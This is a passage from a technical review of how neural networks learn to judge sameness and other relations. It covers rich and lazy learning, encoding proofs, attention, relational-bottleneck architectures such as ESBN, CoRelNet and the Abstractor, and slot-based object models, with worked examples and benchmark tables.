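| First item | Second item | Score | With ρ = 1 | With ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 2) | (3, 2) | 8 − 2ρ | 6 | −2 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

For the identical pair, the subtraction gives 0 and the score is positive for any $\rho$. For the pair (1, 2) and (3, 2), the sums are 3 and 5. The score is negative only if $\rho$ is greater than 4, so the negative output weights have to be large. If the numbers are random, the network correctly classifies a "different" pair with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\rho$, which is 50% for $\rho = 1$, 87% for $\rho = 5$ and 99.4% for $\rho = 100$.

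The network wrongly classifies (1, 2) and (2, 1) as the same at every value of $\rho$, because the numbers in each item add up to 3. Items made of random numbers almost never have exactly equal sums, but their sums are often close, which is why $\rho$ has to be so large.

Adding units with different weights solves the problem. Suppose four more units use the difference between an item's two numbers instead of their sum. This difference is −1 for (1, 2) and 1 for (2, 1), so the new units contribute 0 − 2ρ. The total score becomes 6 − 2ρ, which is −4 for $\rho = 5$, and the network correctly answers "different". The identical pair scores 8. Two items with the same sum and the same difference must be identical, so at least one of the two subtractions applies to every "different" pair. Longer vectors need more such weightings, at least one per number. The networks that Tong and Pehlevan trained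 had between 1,024 and 4,096 hidden units.

The subtracting units are a simple form of the subtraction templates that Kim and colleagues proposed for convolutional networks.

### Rich and lazy learning

Setting weights by hand shows that a solution exists, but not that training will find it. Tong and Pehlevan argue that whether it does depends on how far training moves the hidden units from their random starting weights. In rich learning, the hidden units change a lot and come to respond to whatever matters for the task. In lazy learning, they hardly change, so the network relies on the random responses it started with.

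In their network, one number, $\gamma$, controls the richness:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt{d}} \sum_i a_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the two items joined together, $d$ is the number of values in each item, $w_i$ holds the weights into hidden unit $i$, and $a_i$ is that unit's output weight. The function $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with 0. If $\gamma$ is tiny, the network multiplies the sum by a huge number and learning is lazy, meaning that very small changes in the weights are enough to fit the training data. The weights have to change much more when $\gamma$ is 1.

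Rich learning produces the kind of weights that the four-unit network has. A hidden unit with a positive output weight pushes the answer towards "same". Back-propagation adds a little of each "same" pair that activates the unit to its weights, and subtracts a little of each "different" pair that does. The two halves of a "same" pair are identical, so the unit's weights for the first and second items grow alike. For a unit with a negative output weight, back-propagation subtracts "same" pairs and adds "different" ones, and the two sets of weights become opposites. Because these weights come from the training items and vary from unit to unit, the units do not all miss the same pairs.

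Tong and Pehlevan prove part of this. For a simplified network that squares its hidden responses and has unlimited data, they show that the weights that best separate the two classes have exactly this form. For the ordinary network they rely on an approximation, treating each hidden unit as a separate random process, and check it against simulations. The approximation gives the accuracy on new items after rich learning from $L$ training items:

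$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1 + \Phi(z)}{2}, \qquad z^2 = \frac{2L(L-1)}{13(\pi - 2)}$$

Here $z$ is the positive root. Half of the test pairs are "same" pairs, which such a network always gets right, and they account for the 1 in the numerator. $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the share of "different" pairs the network gets right. For those pairs, the summed responses of the positive units and of the negative units are about equal on average, and the network answers correctly if $\rho$ times the negative sum exceeds the positive sum. In trained networks $\rho$ is only about 1.5, which is where the 13 in the formula comes from. A $\rho$ of this size is enough because each sum contains many independent terms, about $L(L-1)$ by the researchers' estimate, so chance variations largely cancel out.

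The formula predicts 91% accuracy for three training items, 95% for four and 97% for five. It does not apply to two items, because the positive and negative output weights are then equally large. In that case the network misjudges half of the "different" pairs and scores 75%. The simulated networks matched these predictions closely, although Tong and Pehlevan recorded each network's best test score during training, which somewhat overstates its accuracy.

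The three items form nine ordered pairs, and the network trained on those pairs repeatedly. Geiger and colleagues instead counted training examples, each of which was a new pair, so their figure of 1,000 is compatible with these results.

The number of values in each item, $d$, does not appear in the formula, and in the simulations longer items made no difference to rich networks. Lazy networks were very sensitive to $d$. They can still learn the task because their random units carry weak clues, but they need many training items to combine them. For example, a unit that adds up all the numbers in a pair gives $2S$ for a "same" pair and $S + S'$ for a "different" one, where $S$ and $S'$ are the sums of the values in each item. $2S$ has twice the variance of $S + S'$, so extreme responses are more common for "same" pairs.

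For an infinitely wide lazy network, Tong and Pehlevan prove that the test error is at most of the order of $e^{-L/d^2}$. The number of training items needed for a given accuracy therefore grows at most with the square of the item length $d$, so doubling $d$ multiplies the number by at most about four. This is only an upper bound, and a lazy network might need fewer. In the simulations, however, the number did grow roughly as $d^2$, and lazy networks often needed hundreds or thousands of training items.

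The researchers also added random noise, so that two versions of the same item were no longer identical. With enough training items, rich networks came close to the best accuracy possible for someone who knew how the items and the noise were generated. Lazy networks tended to level off at a lower accuracy.

An ordinary network can thus learn sameness quickly or slowly depending on a setting earlier experimenters seldom examined. This supports the training proposal, at least for items the designer has already separated. Tong and Pehlevan speculate that pigeons and people may differ in a similar way, with pigeons closer to the lazy end, but acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure richness in a living brain.

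### Checks on pictures

Tong and Pehlevan then tested the same kind of multilayer perceptron on three image tasks. One was PSVRT, which uses squares of random pixels; convolutional networks had difficulty with it as the images grew larger. Rich networks needed far fewer training patterns than lazy ones to judge new patterns. Their accuracy stayed perfect as the images grew, while that of lazy networks fell.

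This result does not quite overturn the earlier one, because the pictures were easier. Kim and colleagues let the squares fall anywhere, whereas Tong and Pehlevan placed them in a grid, usually five cells by five. A grid of that size has only 300 pairs of cells, few enough that a network with thousands of hidden units could learn a subtraction for each. But the lazy networks did worse on the same grid, so richness does have an effect.

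The second task used pentominoes, shapes made of five squares joined along their edges. Two shapes counted as the same if one was a rotation of the other, but not if it was a mirror image. The researchers kept some of the 18 such shapes for testing. Rich networks again learned from fewer shapes, though their accuracy fell somewhat in larger images. When Gülçehre and Bengio introduced a pentomino task in 2016, their multilayer perceptron did no better than chance, so they argued for teaching a network in stages, which Tong and Pehlevan's rich networks did not need.

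In both tasks, the rich networks' weights had the expected pattern. Units with a positive output weight had the same weights for every cell of the grid, and units with a negative output weight had opposite weights for some cells. The lazy networks' weights had no visible structure. Tong and Pehlevan see the pattern as a sign that the network has formed abstractions, which is relevant to whether multilayer perceptrons develop symbol-like codes.

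The third task used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network had to decide whether two photographs belonged to the same class, and was tested on classes absent from training. A convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet first turned each photograph into a vector. Richer networks generally did better, but the richest did worst of all. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that it may have overfitted, learning details of the training photographs that did not help with new ones. Overfitting may be only part of the reason, because they recorded each network's best score during training, which should have hidden any late decline. The task also differs from the others because two photographs of different dogs have little in common number by number. Subtracting one from the other is therefore not enough, and success depends on how the vectors group the classes.

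### A proof that multilayer perceptrons fail

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They proved that transformers can learn sameness and apply it to new symbols, while multilayer perceptrons cannot.

In a template task, each template is a string of placeholders, such as αα or αβ, with a label. Replacing the placeholders with symbols produces examples, so AA and BB come from the first template and AB from the second. The network trains on some symbols and must then label strings made from others. The same-different task is the simplest case. The identity rules ABA and ABB are also templates, and one version of relational match-to-sample requires 40 templates. Word problems such as "If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?" fit the format too.

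The proof about multilayer perceptrons assumes one-hot coding, which here gives each symbol its own slot at each position. Suppose there are two positions and four symbols, A, B, C and D, and the network trains only on strings of A and B. The slots for C and D always hold 0 during training, so the weights that lead out of them never change, as Marcus pointed out.

Suppose we swap the weights for the C and D slots in the second position. Both sets are still random numbers from the same distribution, so training was just as likely to produce the swapped network as the original. Since the swap turns the network's response to CC into its response to CD, the two responses must be equal when averaged over all random starting weights.

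The two strings have different correct answers. If the label is 1 for "same" and −1 for "different", no single average output can be close to both. For at least one of the strings, the expected squared error is 1 or more, which is no better than always answering 0. Adding more examples of A and B, adding layers or training for longer does not help. The proof also covers Adam, a widely used variant of the usual training method.

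Boix-Adserà and colleagues note that weights that solve the task exist, but that training does not find them. They present the theorem as support for Marcus's criticism of neural networks.

### Why the encoding decides the matter

Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (MLPs are multilayer perceptrons), showed that the proof depends on feeding the one-hot code straight into the network. Networks usually pass the code through an embedding table first, which replaces each symbol with a list of numbers. If those numbers are random, the proof fails.

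Direct one-hot coding gives C a separate slot in each position, and nothing in the input marks the two slots as the same symbol. The proof can therefore swap C and D in only one position. An embedding table gives C the same vector in both positions, so any swap must apply to both. A swap can then turn CC into DD but not into CD, so the contradiction does not arise.

The table's entry for an unseen symbol keeps its random starting values throughout training, just as the one-hot weights do. But all symbols share the next layer's weights. Every symbol in training has some value in every place in its vector, so training has adjusted all of those weights by the time C appears. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about properties. If a network has a separate slot for each colour and shape, and trains on red squares and blue circles, it may be able to handle a red circle. If no circle appears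 in training, the weights from the circle slot remain random, and the network's response to circles is unpredictable.

Tong and Pehlevan tested this on the task that the theorem had seemed to rule out. They gave a multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers a random embedding table, trained it on half of the symbols and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy was clearly above chance with more than about 500 symbols in total, and nearly perfect with more than about 4,000.

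Those numbers are much higher than the three to five items that rich networks needed in the 2025 paper. The encoding does not explain the difference, because that paper's random vectors are equivalent to one-hot symbols passed through a fixed embedding table. The networks differed in depth, width and training settings. Richness may also explain part of the difference, but nobody has separated these factors.

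The theorem therefore holds under its assumptions, as does Marcus's original observation. Both concern items whose codes have nothing in common with those in training. In effect, a new symbol is out of distribution under direct one-hot coding but in distribution under a random embedding. A shared embedding table is arguably built-in structure too, since it guarantees that a symbol has the same code wherever it occurs. However, the table does not compare symbols, so the network still has to learn the comparison from examples.

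### What transformers gain from attention

Boix-Adserà and colleagues' comparison of transformers with multilayer perceptrons is also less direct than it seems, because they gave only the transformer an embedding table. Their result about transformers is still informative, because it shows how much attention contributes before any training.

An attention layer takes the dot product of the vectors in every pair of positions, including each position with itself. With random embeddings, the product of a vector with itself is large, and the product of two different vectors is close to 0. All the products are therefore large for AA and CC, while for AB only the products of each symbol with itself are large. The table of products thus depends on which positions match, not on which symbols fill them.

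The theorem covers a very wide transformer with one layer in which only the final output weights change during training. Everything before them stays random, which makes this an extreme case of lazy learning. With high probability, the network's error on a string of new symbols is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the task and the network's settings. $D$ measures the diversity of the data and is large when no symbol appears in a large share of the examples. Both $n$ and $D$ have to grow for the error to approach zero, so many examples made from a handful of symbols are not enough. The theorem applies to any set of templates, as long as no string fits two of them.

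In practice, the transformers needed a lot of data, even for tasks with two templates. Boix-Adserà and colleagues reduced the amount about tenfold by adding one adjustable number to each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer), which lets the head directly use the products between embeddings. They also found that some heads in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had acquired a similar pattern during pretraining. The pretrained GPT-2 learned to tell ABA from ABB better than the same network with random starting weights. Pretraining may therefore supply some of the inductive bias that a designer could otherwise build in.

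Attention does not always help on relational tasks. In their 2024 paper, Tong and Pehlevan also had networks find the odd one out in a set of points. Multilayer perceptrons did better than transformers on this task and used less computation.

Transformers also have trouble copying new items, the task Marcus started from. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained transformers to output whatever symbol they received, and the larger the embeddings were, the worse the networks did with new symbols. Learning to copy A changes the weights mainly in the direction of A's vector. When vectors have many dimensions, a new random vector is almost perpendicular to all the old ones, so what the network has learned about A and B has almost no effect on a new symbol D. The researchers prove this only for the beginning of training, when the error on new symbols fails to fall. Adding a second adjustable number to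 each head solves this problem by letting the head pass a symbol's vector straight through. Adding both numbers to each head of GPT-2, 288 in a model with 117 million weights, also made it slightly better at predicting ordinary text from Wikipedia.

The recurrent network that learned ABA did reproduce new items. But each item was a vector of only two numbers, so a new one could not be perpendicular to all twenty vectors used in training.

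## Networks built to compare: relation networks and the relational bottleneck

An ordinary network can learn to compare two items, but whether it does depends on the encoding, the training method and the amount of data. Several research groups have therefore built the comparison into the network. Their designs differ mainly in how much information about the objects reaches the layers after the comparison.

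### Relation networks

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, proposed a module called the relation network. It applies one learned function to every pair of objects, adds up the results and computes an answer from the total:

$$\text{RN}(O) = f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j)\Big)$$

Here $o_i$ and $o_j$ are the embeddings of two objects, and $f$ and $g$ are multilayer perceptrons. Because every pair goes through the same $g$, whatever $g$ learns from one pair also applies to the others. A multilayer perceptron that took in all the objects at once would have to learn the comparison separately for each pair of positions.

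Santoro and colleagues used regions of a picture as objects, since a picture doesn't come with a list of the objects in it. A convolutional network reduced each picture to an 8 × 8 grid, and the relation network treated each of the 64 cells as an object, tagged with its position. This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, counting both orders and each cell paired with itself. A 16 × 16 grid would give 65,536 pairs.

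Santoro and colleagues tested the module on CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions such as whether any rubber object is the same size as the yellow cylinder. The network answered 95.5% of the questions correctly, while people scored 92.6% and the best comparable earlier network 68.5%. Part of the improvement came from better tuning, since their own retuned version of the earlier network scored 76.6%. The difference was larger on questions that compare an attribute of two objects, where the relation network scored 97.1% and the retuned network 75.4%. The original version of that network had scored 52.3% on these questions, about as well as guessing from how common each answer was.

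CLEVR mixes several kinds of question, so Santoro and colleagues also made a simpler set, Sort-of-CLEVR, that separates relational questions from the rest. Each picture has six objects, each a different colour and either a square or a circle. "What is the shape of the grey object?" is not relational, while "What is the shape of the object farthest from the grey one?" is. A convolutional network with a relation network on top scored above 94% on both kinds. With a multilayer perceptron instead, it did as well on the non-relational questions but scored only 63% on the relational ones, and 52.3% on those about the nearest or farthest object, where guessing would give 50%. Santoro and colleagues report no human score for this set.

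The same programs generated all these test pictures and the training pictures, drawing objects from a short list. Sort-of-CLEVR has twelve kinds of object (six colours and two shapes), so a network can learn to recognise each kind and compare the labels. On PSVRT, which has at least 512 kinds of item and requires the network to separate them, Kim and colleagues' relation network struggled much as ordinary convolutional networks did. A grid cell may contain half of one item or parts of two, so $g$ has to group the parts into items before it can compare them.

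### The similarity matrix

A relation network has another weakness, even when it receives the objects separately. The function $g$ receives all the features of both objects and may pass on any of them. If most of the "same" pairs in training contain something red, $g$ can learn to detect redness instead of sameness.

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, argue that networks should instead have a relational bottleneck. They define this as any mechanism that lets only relations between objects, not the objects' own features, reach the part of the network that reasons. The usual mechanism is the dot product, which multiplies two objects' embeddings element by element and sums the results, giving a single number that measures how similar the objects are.

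Suppose the embedding of a dog is (3, 1), a cat (1, −2), a plane (2, 2) and a car (−1, 2). The sequences dog, cat, dog and plane, car, plane both follow the rule ABA. The dot product of the dog with itself is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, and that of the dog with the cat is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1. Doing this for every pair of positions gives one matrix for each sequence:

$$\begin{pmatrix}10&1&10\\1&5&1\\10&1&10\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}8&2&8\\2&5&2\\8&2&8\end{pmatrix}$$

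Most of these models then apply a softmax, a function that turns each row into positive shares adding up to 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.00&0.50\\0.02&0.96&0.02\\0.50&0.00&0.50\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.00&0.50\\0.05&0.91&0.05\\0.50&0.00&0.50\end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices are now almost the same, although one comes from animals and the other from vehicles. The ABB sequence dog, cat, cat gives a clearly different matrix, with 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 in its first row. If all embeddings had the same length and different objects were always perpendicular, every ABA sequence would give exactly the same matrix. Whatever reads the matrix would then have to treat new objects like familiar ones, because its input would be identical.

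Real embeddings only come close to this. The small difference between 0.96 and 0.91 carries a little information about the objects, and two cats that differ only in one ear may score nearly as high as two identical cats. The part that reads the matrix therefore needs a threshold for "same", and the CLIP-pretrained transformer sometimes went wrong at this step.

### The Emergent Symbol Binding Network

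Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, built a bottleneck into a network that takes in one image at a time. Their Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) has an encoder, which turns each image into an embedding, and a controller, which produces the answer. The controller is an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to hold information over many steps. It never receives the embeddings and interacts with the encoder only through a memory with two columns, one for embeddings and one for keys, which are lists of numbers that the controller writes.

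For the sequence dog, cat, dog, the network works as follows:

1. When the dog arrives, the memory is empty. The network stores the dog's embedding next to a key from the controller, $k_1$.
2. When the cat arrives, the network takes the dot product of its embedding with the stored dog. The match is poor, so the controller receives $k_1$ with a low confidence value. The network then stores the cat next to a new key, $k_2$.
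3. When the second dog arrives, it matches the stored dog far better than the stored cat. The controller receives mostly $k_1$, this time with high confidence.

The controller can learn to identify a sequence as ABA when the third item retrieves the first key. A plane, a car and a plane would retrieve nearly the same keys in the same order, so the controller would give the same answer. The keys work somewhat like the variables in Marcus's argument, because each can stand for whatever object the network has stored with it. Webb and colleagues found that a trained network's keys were almost the same for training images and new ones.

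The confidence value is necessary because the controller receives an average of the stored keys, with weights that add up to 1. If the memory holds only one item, that item gets a weight of 1 however poor the match. Without the confidence value, the network scored 50% on the same-different task.

Webb and colleagues tested the network on images of 100 typographic characters, most of which they withheld from training. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the withheld characters in the hardest version of each task, averaged over ten runs. In the distribution-of-three task, the first row shows three characters. The second row has the same three in any order, but with one missing, and the network has to choose the missing character.

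| Task | Characters in training | ESBN | Transformer | Relation network | LSTM | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-different | 2 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 66.8 | 54.8 | 50 |
| Relational match-to-sample | 5 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 60.7 | 50 |
| Distribution-of-three | 5 | 99.7 | 32.1 | 26.5 | 34.8 | 25 |
| Identity rules | 5 | 99.2 | 67.1 | 41.4 | 62.5 | 25 |

Two characters make only four same-different problems, so the ESBN learned the task from four examples. On the other three tasks, it reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 100 to 200 weight updates, whereas the other networks needed thousands or tens of thousands.

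The ordinary networks failed only when training included very few characters. When trained on fifteen characters, the transformer and the LSTM both scored at least 92% on all four tasks. The test characters were new but of the same general kind as the training characters, so the experiment was closer to an in-distribution test with very little training data than to a test on visibly different items.

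The scores depend on a further step, which the researchers call temporal context normalisation. Before any comparison, the network subtracts from each embedding value its average over the items in the current problem, then divides by the spread. When a problem has only two items, this step already largely separates same from different. Two identical embeddings both become zeros, while two different ones become opposites, with about 1 in one embedding and −1 in the other wherever they differed. For relational match-to-sample, the researchers normalised each of the three pairs separately, which also gave the network information about which items belong together.

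Without this normalisation step, the ESBN was at chance on the same-different task however many characters it had trained on, and it scored 51.0% on relational match-to-sample after training on five. Webb and colleagues say more tuning might have helped, because training did not converge in some of these runs. But normalisation does not fully explain the ESBN's advantage. The other networks in the table had it too, and on identity rules the ESBN still scored 95.2% without it, against 38.6% for the transformer.

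### CoRelNet

Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, asked how much of the ESBN's architecture was necessary. Their network, CoRelNet, has no memory or controller. It computes the softmaxed similarity matrix for all the items at once and feeds it to a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer. On the same four tasks, CoRelNet generalised at least as well as the ESBN.

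They then changed one part at a time. When the multilayer perceptron received the embeddings as well as the matrix, accuracy on new objects fell, presumably because the network could again learn about particular objects. Accuracy also fell when the network multiplied the two embeddings by separate learned matrices before taking the dot product. That network could have recovered the plain dot product by making the two matrices equal, but it did not learn to do so.

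The encoder hardly needed training. One with random weights did about as well, so the rest of the network had only to learn how to read the matrix. Kerg and colleagues explain that a plain dot product always scores identical objects higher than different ones, though this holds only when embeddings have equal length, since (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself and 3 with (3, 0). A random encoder was enough only because two matching items were the same image, pixel for pixel. When the researchers gave each shape a background colour that the network had to ignore, the random encoder did poorly. Even a trained encoder often needed strong regularisation, a penalty that discourages it from representing more than it needs.

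CoRelNet could also handle some relations it had not seen in training. After training on triplets of the forms AAA, ABA and BAA, it matched triplets of the forms ABC and AAB almost perfectly. With rows of four items, its accuracy dropped when the researchers left both ABAA and ABAB out of training, but not when they left out only one.

Kerg and colleagues also compared networks on small pictures of coloured shapes. They trained the networks on shapes made of five squares and tested them on shapes made of six. Results differed greatly across three of their tasks. The table shows percentage accuracy on the six-square shapes.

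| Task | CoRelNet | Transformer | LSTM | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two shapes the same? | 94.7 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 92.9 |
| Do two rows follow the same pattern? | 97.7 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Do two shapes match in colour, in shape, in both or in neither? | 47.2 | 89.1 | 80.1 | 77.5 |

The bottleneck made no real difference when the network only had to judge simple sameness. It helped greatly when the network had to compare one pattern with another, such as AAB with AAB, where the other networks did no better than guessing. It worsened performance on the task that required separate answers about colour and shape. CoRelNet has a single similarity score for each pair, so a red square and a blue square may get the same score as a red square and a red circle.

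### The Abstractor

The Abstractor, which Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023) describe in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, puts a bottleneck inside a transformer. An ordinary attention layer already computes a matrix of comparisons, $R_{ij}$, but uses it to mix the features of the items. Its output for item $i$ is

$$\sum_j R_{ij}\,v(x_j)$$

where $v(x_j)$ holds features of item $j$. The Abstractor replaces these features with a symbol $s_j$:

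$$\sum_j R_{ij}\,s_j$$

In the simplest version, each symbol is a list of numbers that depends only on an item's position in the sequence. With the matrix from the dog and cat example, the output for the first item is $0.5\,s_1 + 0.5\,s_3$. This output shows that the first item matches itself and the third, but it contains no information about dogs. The sequence plane, car, plane gives the same output.

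A plain dot product gives the same result whichever item comes first, so it cannot represent a relation such as "larger than". The Abstractor can, because it passes the two items through different encoders before it compares them. If one encoder turns an item of size $a$ into $(a, 1)$ and the other turns an item of size $b$ into $(1, -b)$, the dot product is $a - b$, which is 2 for sizes 5 and 3 and −2 for sizes 3 and 5. An Abstractor can also make several comparisons in parallel, such as one for colour and one for shape.

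To test this, Altabaa and colleagues put 64 random vectors in a fixed order and trained networks to judge which of two came first. CoRelNet with a plain dot product could not learn the task at all, and neither could a multilayer perceptron. The Abstractor and a version of CoRelNet with two encoders did learn it. The test used new pairs of the same 64 objects, so it showed that these two networks could infer that A comes before C from other pairs, but it did not show whether they could place an unfamiliar object in the order.

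The Abstractor also did much better than CoRelNet at recognising valid triplets in the card game SET, where players check colour, number, pattern and shape separately. It needed far fewer examples than a standard transformer to learn to sort a list of objects.

A single comparison may not suit every relation. Kerg and colleagues found that networks generalise sameness well with a plain dot product and worse with separate encoders, while Altabaa and colleagues found that a plain dot product makes order impossible to learn. In both cases, the designer's choice of comparison affected which relations were easy or hard to learn.

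### Finding the objects first

The ESBN, CoRelNet and the Abstractor all need the objects supplied separately, usually as one image per item in a fixed order. If a picture contains several objects, a network has to find them first. A common method is slot attention, which uses a fixed number of embeddings, called slots, that can each come to represent one object. In each of several rounds, the slots compete for regions of the picture, and each slot is updated from the regions assigned to it. The network learns this by reconstructing the picture from the slots, so nobody has to label the objects.

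Object-Centric Relational Abstraction (OCRA) combines slot attention with a relational bottleneck. It takes dot products between the features in different slots, adds information about the objects' positions, and passes the result to a transformer. Slot Abstractors replace the transformer with several Abstractor layers.

*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) compares a range of such networks on versions of the ESBN tasks that put several characters in one picture. The networks were trained on only five of the 100 characters. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the other 95.

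| Network | Uses slots | Same-different | Relational match-to-sample | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 66.6 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| Transformer | Yes | 68.5 | 74.0 | 78.3 |
| Relation network | Yes | 77.3 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| OCRA | Yes | 88.0 | 85.3 | 92.8 |
| Slot-DWN | Yes | 98.6 | 88.5 | 91.5 |

The networks with slots all started from pretrained slot attention, so the differences between them come from how they compare the slots. The transformer and the relation network had slots but no relational bottleneck, and they did worse than OCRA on all three tasks. OCRA's advantage again depended on having little training data. When training included all 100 characters, the transformer scored 98.5% on the same-different task and OCRA 97.3%.

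Slot-DWN is a network that Say Eren and colleagues published in November 2026. It turns each slot into a string of bits, then compares each bit with the bit in the same position in another object's string. It makes these comparisons with small look-up tables, using the same tables for every pair of objects. On the same-different task, Slot-DWN has about half as many trainable parameters as OCRA. With only two characters in training, Slot-DWN scored 85.3% and OCRA scored 66.5%.

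When Say Eren and colleagues also had the network learn which bits to compare, its accuracy on relational match-to-sample fell from 88.5% to 65.9%. As in the CoRelNet experiments, the network did better when the designers fixed the comparison than when it had to learn one.

Puebla and Bowers, who had not designed any of these models, gave six of them a harder test. Two used slot attention: one combined it with a relation network, and the other was OCRA. Two others shifted attention between parts of the picture, and two were vision transformers, including the CLIP-pretrained one. Besides the same-different task, the networks had to choose which of two shapes matched a third, decide whether two pairs showed the same relation, and do relational match-to-sample. As with ResNet-50, the networks were trained only on squiggles but also tested on thirteen other kinds of picture.

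The models designed to find objects could often find them even in unfamiliar kinds of pictures. On the simpler tasks, this helped the models learn relations and apply them to new pictures better than ResNet-50 did. They still struggled with the harder tasks and picture sets, and Puebla and Bowers concluded that abstract visual reasoning remains an open problem for such networks.

A network can therefore find the objects and still compare them wrongly. A bottleneck guarantees that the network treats two problems alike if they produce the same similarity matrix, but unfamiliar pictures may not produce the right matrix. An encoder trained on thin outlines may give two different filled shapes nearly the same embedding, and their dot product will then be high. The withheld characters were a milder test because they looked more like the training items.

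### Progressive matrices

Designers of these networks also use puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. The solver sees a grid of panels with one missing, works out how features such as shape or size change across the grid, and chooses the missing panel from several options. Researchers have applied relation networks to Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), a large computer-generated collection of these puzzles. Here the networks compare panels instead of regions of a picture.

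PGM includes ordinary tests, which resemble the training puzzles, and tests of extrapolation, in which features take values outside the training range. According to Say Eren and colleagues, models with nearly perfect scores on the ordinary tests fall to near chance on extrapolation. The same happens when a test applies rules to a feature that those rules did not govern in training. High scores on this type of puzzle can also be misleading because the answer options may give away the answer. A model that received only the options, without the grid, came close to the best scores of its time for this reason.

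Say Eren and colleagues made a simpler set of puzzles with one object in each panel, which varies in shape, size, shade and rotation. They trained networks on 5,000 puzzles with simple geometric shapes, then tested them on puzzles with the same shapes and with new ones such as stars and card suits. When a puzzle had one rule, Slot Abstractors scored 99.5% with familiar shapes and 92.3% with new ones. With three rules, they scored 88.3% and 78.3%. OCRA did slightly worse throughout. Slot-DWN scored lower still, at 80.3% and 70.4% with three rules, and its designers think that comparing only matching bits makes it hard to combine several rules.

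These drops are much smaller than those on PGM, but the test is also easier because only the shapes were new. The sizes, shades and rotations came from the same lists as in training. A bottleneck is well suited to new shapes, since the rule stays the same and the matrix leaves out the shapes themselves. It helps less with unfamiliar sizes, because the encoder may not keep them in order.

### What the designer supplies

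The strong results come from experiments in which the designer built in part of the solution. The ESBN received its objects one at a time, normalised against each other and, in relational match-to-sample, grouped into pairs. Its memory then compared them with a dot product, which is close to a ready-made test for sameness. The network still had to learn how to use the comparison, but it did not have to discover sameness. Its success is therefore little evidence of how a child, or an ordinary network, might acquire the relation.

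Webb and colleagues partly answer this objection in their review by pointing out that a dot product between two learned encoders can approximate any relation between two objects. The designer therefore fixes only the form of the comparison, and training determines its content. The review is right about what a network with two learned encoders can represent, but the CoRelNet experiments show that such a network may not learn sameness.

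A channel that carries only comparisons may also harm tasks that depend on the objects themselves. To answer a question about a story, a reader has to know who the characters are as well as how they are related. Altabaa and colleagues call such tasks partially relational and suggest running an Abstractor alongside an ordinary transformer, so that the final stage receives both relations and features. They report that this helped on mathematical problems. But Kerg and colleagues found that letting features back into CoRelNet made it worse at handling new objects. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that human reasoning mixes the abstract with the concrete, and suggest a bottleneck that can let through more or less information about the objects.

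Proponents of the relational bottleneck defend it mainly on the grounds that it reduces the training data a network needs. In 2020, Webb and colleagues concluded that a network needs some way of binding variables to achieve human-like abstraction. That is hard to maintain, at least for sameness, because ordinary pretrained transformers succeed on same-different pictures. The later review argues more narrowly, accepting that large language models can solve some analogy problems as well as college students but noting that they train on far more text than a person meets in a lifetime. According to the review, young children typically learn a relational task from fewer than about 20 examples, while standard networks need thousands and the ESBN can learn from four.

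The review also describes a study of counting. Children learn to hand over one object on request, then two, then three, and at around five they quickly master larger numbers. The ESBN showed a similar jump, but a transformer took about as long to learn each new number as the one before, and an LSTM took longer each time.

The figure of four examples is less impressive than it sounds, because young children have had years of experience with objects and do not receive them already separated and normalised. Ordinary networks may also need less data than these comparisons suggest. Tong and Pehlevan's multilayer perceptrons needed only a handful of items when learning was rich, although those items were random vectors, which are easier to tell apart than pictures of characters. Webb and colleagues also trained all the networks in their main comparison at a single learning rate, so better training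 might have narrowed the gap between the ESBN and the ordinary networks.

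## How trained networks compute relations, and what makes them do so

Test scores alone do not show whether a network compares two items or relies on a shortcut, so researchers have begun to examine and alter the internal workings of trained networks.

### Causal interventions

Researchers can study a network's internal activity by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property from it, such as whether two shapes match. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not be using it. A causal intervention is a stronger test, in which the researcher changes the activity and checks whether the network's answer changes as expected.

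Tong and Pehlevan's network of four hidden units gives a simple example. Two of its units compute the difference between the sums of the two items, and the network weights this difference by ρ. With ρ = 5, the pair (1, 2) and (3, 2) scores 8 − 5 × 2 = −2, so the network answers "different". Now suppose we replace the activity of those two units with the activity recorded when the network runs on two identical items, which is 0. The score becomes 8 − 5 × 0 = 8 and the answer changes to "same", although the input is still (1, 2) and (3, 2), so the answer must depend on the activity of those two units.

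Researchers call this patching. They also use ablation, which means switching units off to see whether the network needs them. Without its subtracting units, the small network would answer "same" to every pair.

### Identity rules in a language model

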